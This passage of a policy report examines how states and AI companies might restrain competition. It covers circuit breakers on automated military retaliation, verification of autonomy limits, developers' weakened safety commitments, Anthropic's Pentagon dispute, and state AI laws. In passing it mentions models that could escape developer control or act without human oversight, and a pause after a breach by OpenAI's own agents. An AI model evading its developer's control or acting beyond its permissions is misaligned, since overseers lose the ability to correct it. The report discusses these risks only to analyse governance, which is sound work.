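According to the ICRC, armed forces already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Much of the treaty would therefore write current practice into law. Accepting it would seem to require little change, yet the largest military powers still resist, perhaps because they want to keep options they have not yet used. The ICRC argues that bans work best before a weapon spreads, and cites the ban on blinding lasers that states adopted in the 1990s.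 That precedent is encouraging but easy to overrate, because armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does.

### How a military circuit breaker would work

A less ambitious idea is to let machines fight but limit how far they can go before a person has to decide. War has no equivalent of the exchange that paused trading during the 2010 flash crash, so each side would have to build a circuit breaker into its own systems.

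The simplest limit on automated retaliation caps the number of responses. Suppose both sides' machines answer every attack with 1.5 times its force, and one side responds to a false alarm. After ten responses from each side, the last strike would be more than 3,000 times as strong as the imagined attack. If the side that responded to the false alarm allowed its machines only three responses, the exchange would end with the enemy's third response, about 11 times as strong as the imagined attack. The cap works even if the enemy has no limit, provided the enemy's machines only retaliate.

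The pause has to last long enough for people to find out what happened. It would probably need to be at least as long as the six to eight minutes American officers spent on the false alarm of 1979, and longer in cyberspace, where identifying an attacker can take weeks.

A software counter, a duty officer or national leaders could trip the circuit breaker that stops the machines. The counter is the fastest, but it cannot distinguish a malfunction from an invasion. A duty officer can use judgement, but may be able to judge only one unit's part of the fighting. National leaders have the authority to order a general halt and call the other side, but they take the longest to reach. A sensible design would let any of the three stop the machines but require a person to restart them.

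Stopping automatic counter-attacks is risky because the other side's last attack may have been planned rather than retaliatory. An enemy who knows the limit could also send three cheap decoys to exhaust the automatic responses, then launch the real attack. Publishing the limit to reassure a rival who wants peace therefore also helps one who doesn't. To reduce these risks, the circuit breaker can stop counter-attacks while leaving interceptors and other defences running, and it can hand control to people instead of disarming the weapons.

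A government could order all its weapons to stop, but some might not receive the order because they have no radio or the enemy is jamming it. Their next strikes would look like proof of bad faith, even if the order was sincere. A time limit built into each weapon may therefore matter more than a stop button, since it works without a signal.

Leaders also need a way to tell each other that an attack was a mistake. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once if warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. American officials have found China harder to reach. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The AI channel that Trump and Xi announced would help in a crisis only if someone with authority answered it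 within minutes.

### Verification

Mutual limits also depend on whether each side can check the other. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. Autonomy is much harder to inspect because it is mostly software. An update could allow a drone that once needed a pilot's approval to act alone. A state that opened its code to inspectors would also show them how to defeat its weapons.

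Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. A weapon would record each attack, including the operator's approval, and the state using the weapon would lodge a hash of the record, a short code that stops matching if anybody alters the record. The state would keep the record itself secret unless another country disputed the attack. This scheme would make it difficult to invent a human decision afterwards. The record would not show whether the operator had looked at the target carefully or pressed a button after two seconds, and checking it would come too late to stop an exchange of attacks already under way.

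Some rules are easier to check than others. The missing antennas on the Zaporizhzhia drones were visible in the wreckage, so a treaty could require every attack drone to carry a working receiver and a timer, and captured or crashed drones would provide evidence of violations. Limits on automatic retaliation are among the hardest to verify, because a system that has never retaliated looks the same whether or not it is authorized to.

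Limits on building advanced AI may be easier to check than limits on using it in weapons. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 proposal mentioned earlier, would cap the size of training runs and have the parties track chips. The cheap computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones would be much harder to track.

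### Developers' promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay within them. Most of the leading companies have since written safety policies, and several of these take rivals' actions into account. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

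These clauses make sense for a single company. If a rival has already released a model that can help people make a pathogen, withholding a similar one protects few people. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

Anthropic revised its policy again in February 2026 and dropped its central promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a promise to delay, but only if Anthropic considers itself the leader and the risk of catastrophe significant. Competition weakened the company's commitment to stop, which is close to what the overview predicts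 for a firm that wants to be careful. The company did add regular public reports on risk.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of the most capable models. OpenAI's chief scientist has also asked companies to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic nevertheless released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A leader can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk far less than all three slowing down together. Companies that tried to agree on a pace might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to limit output together. They would probably need a government to set the rule or permit the agreement.

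Examples of temporary restraint are easier to find. After a breach by its own agents in July 2026, OpenAI partially paused training to address a specific fault. The pause lasted only two weeks, and the company kept its competitive position.

### Company limits on military use

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. It let the contract lapse, but the work continued, and Palantir later built Maven instead. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025, in an announcement in which two of its executives wrote about global competition for leadership in AI. OpenAI had removed its own general ban on military uses a year earlier.

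In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to 200 million dollars, but it barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 required contracts to allow "any lawful use", and he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused. He said autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control them.

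Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to businesses linked to foreign adversaries. American forces attacked Iran the next day, while Claude was still part of the Maven system. Anthropic sued, and the courts initially split. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation while the case proceeded.

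OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. This seems to illustrate the overview's argument, since the military found another supplier the same day. But OpenAI also felt the need to claim limits, including the same one on directing autonomous weapons. The published wording forbade such use where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That offers little protection if the Pentagon changes its policy, which it can do without asking OpenAI.

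The refusal did not drive Anthropic out of business. Its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, although the publicity may have mattered more than the principle. Nine months later, its Fable 5.2 had the highest reported score on the Remote Labor Index. In the same week in February, Anthropic had dropped a promise that could have made it fall behind other leading AI companies, but kept another even though it lost a large customer as a result. This suggests that a company can show restraint under competition when it has other ways to prosper, which most suppliers that depend on the military lack.

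### Pledges to the White House and state laws

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Because the same deadlines apply to all six companies, none falls behind the others by meeting them. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline risks little beyond embarrassment or the government's displeasure.

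State laws can impose penalties. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
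| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws address a problem described in the overview, that careful developers lose to careless ones. A company can no longer save money by having no safety framework, and the Illinois audits should make it harder to publish one and ignore it. But the fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most 1 million dollars, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

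The state laws barely address the two outcomes of competition that the overview warns of, automation and flash war. California's law requires developers to consider whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or could escape its developer's control, including when the company uses the model internally, as labs that hand research to AI do. However, the law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, including the military's. None of the three laws limits how many workers a firm may replace, and the deadlines in the White House Accord concern companies' internal controls, not jobs or weapons.

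The rules that address automation mostly come from older employment and privacy law. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, and Uber drivers relied on this right in Amsterdam. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators held that a company could not dismiss an employee simply because AI had taken over the work. Such rules slow firms down, but they protect people who already have jobs, while most of the early evidence of AI's effect on employment concerns young people whom firms never hired.

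### Whether restraint hands the advantage to a rival

Critics of all these measures argue that a country or company that holds back gives its rivals the advantage. If democracies limit their weapons and dictatorships do not, the limits may lead to more deaths without preventing any automated attacks. Recent history supports this objection. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They had kept to the ban for years, but Russia had never joined the treaty, and after the invasion of Ukraine they decided it was too dangerous to remain bound by a ban that Russia had not accepted.

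An agreement does not always restrain the countries that sign it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge program to make them. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, but the United States did not suffer for it because its nuclear forces could still deter an attack. Giving up a weapon is much less dangerous when a country has other weapons that do the same job than when it needs that weapon to avoid defeat.

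Supporters of mutual limits reply that some dangers threaten both sides. Russia gains from mines that stop Ukrainian soldiers, but neither side gains from a false alarm that starts a war. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can hold each other to a safe pace when the shared danger is large enough and each can see what the other is doing. Rivals don't need trust or goodwill to cooperate against such dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

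The two arguments apply to different measures. An army that gave up self-guided drones while its enemy kept them would miss far more targets, so a ban on those drones would need strong verification and would probably still fail. A cap on automatic counter-attacks would weaken an army much less, because defences would keep running and people could still strike back a few minutes later. A state may even want such a cap when its rival has none, to protect itself from its own errors. The exception is a state that expects to lose its leaders or its missiles within those minutes. Protecting its missiles and command posts better might do more to make restraint possible than a promise from its rival.
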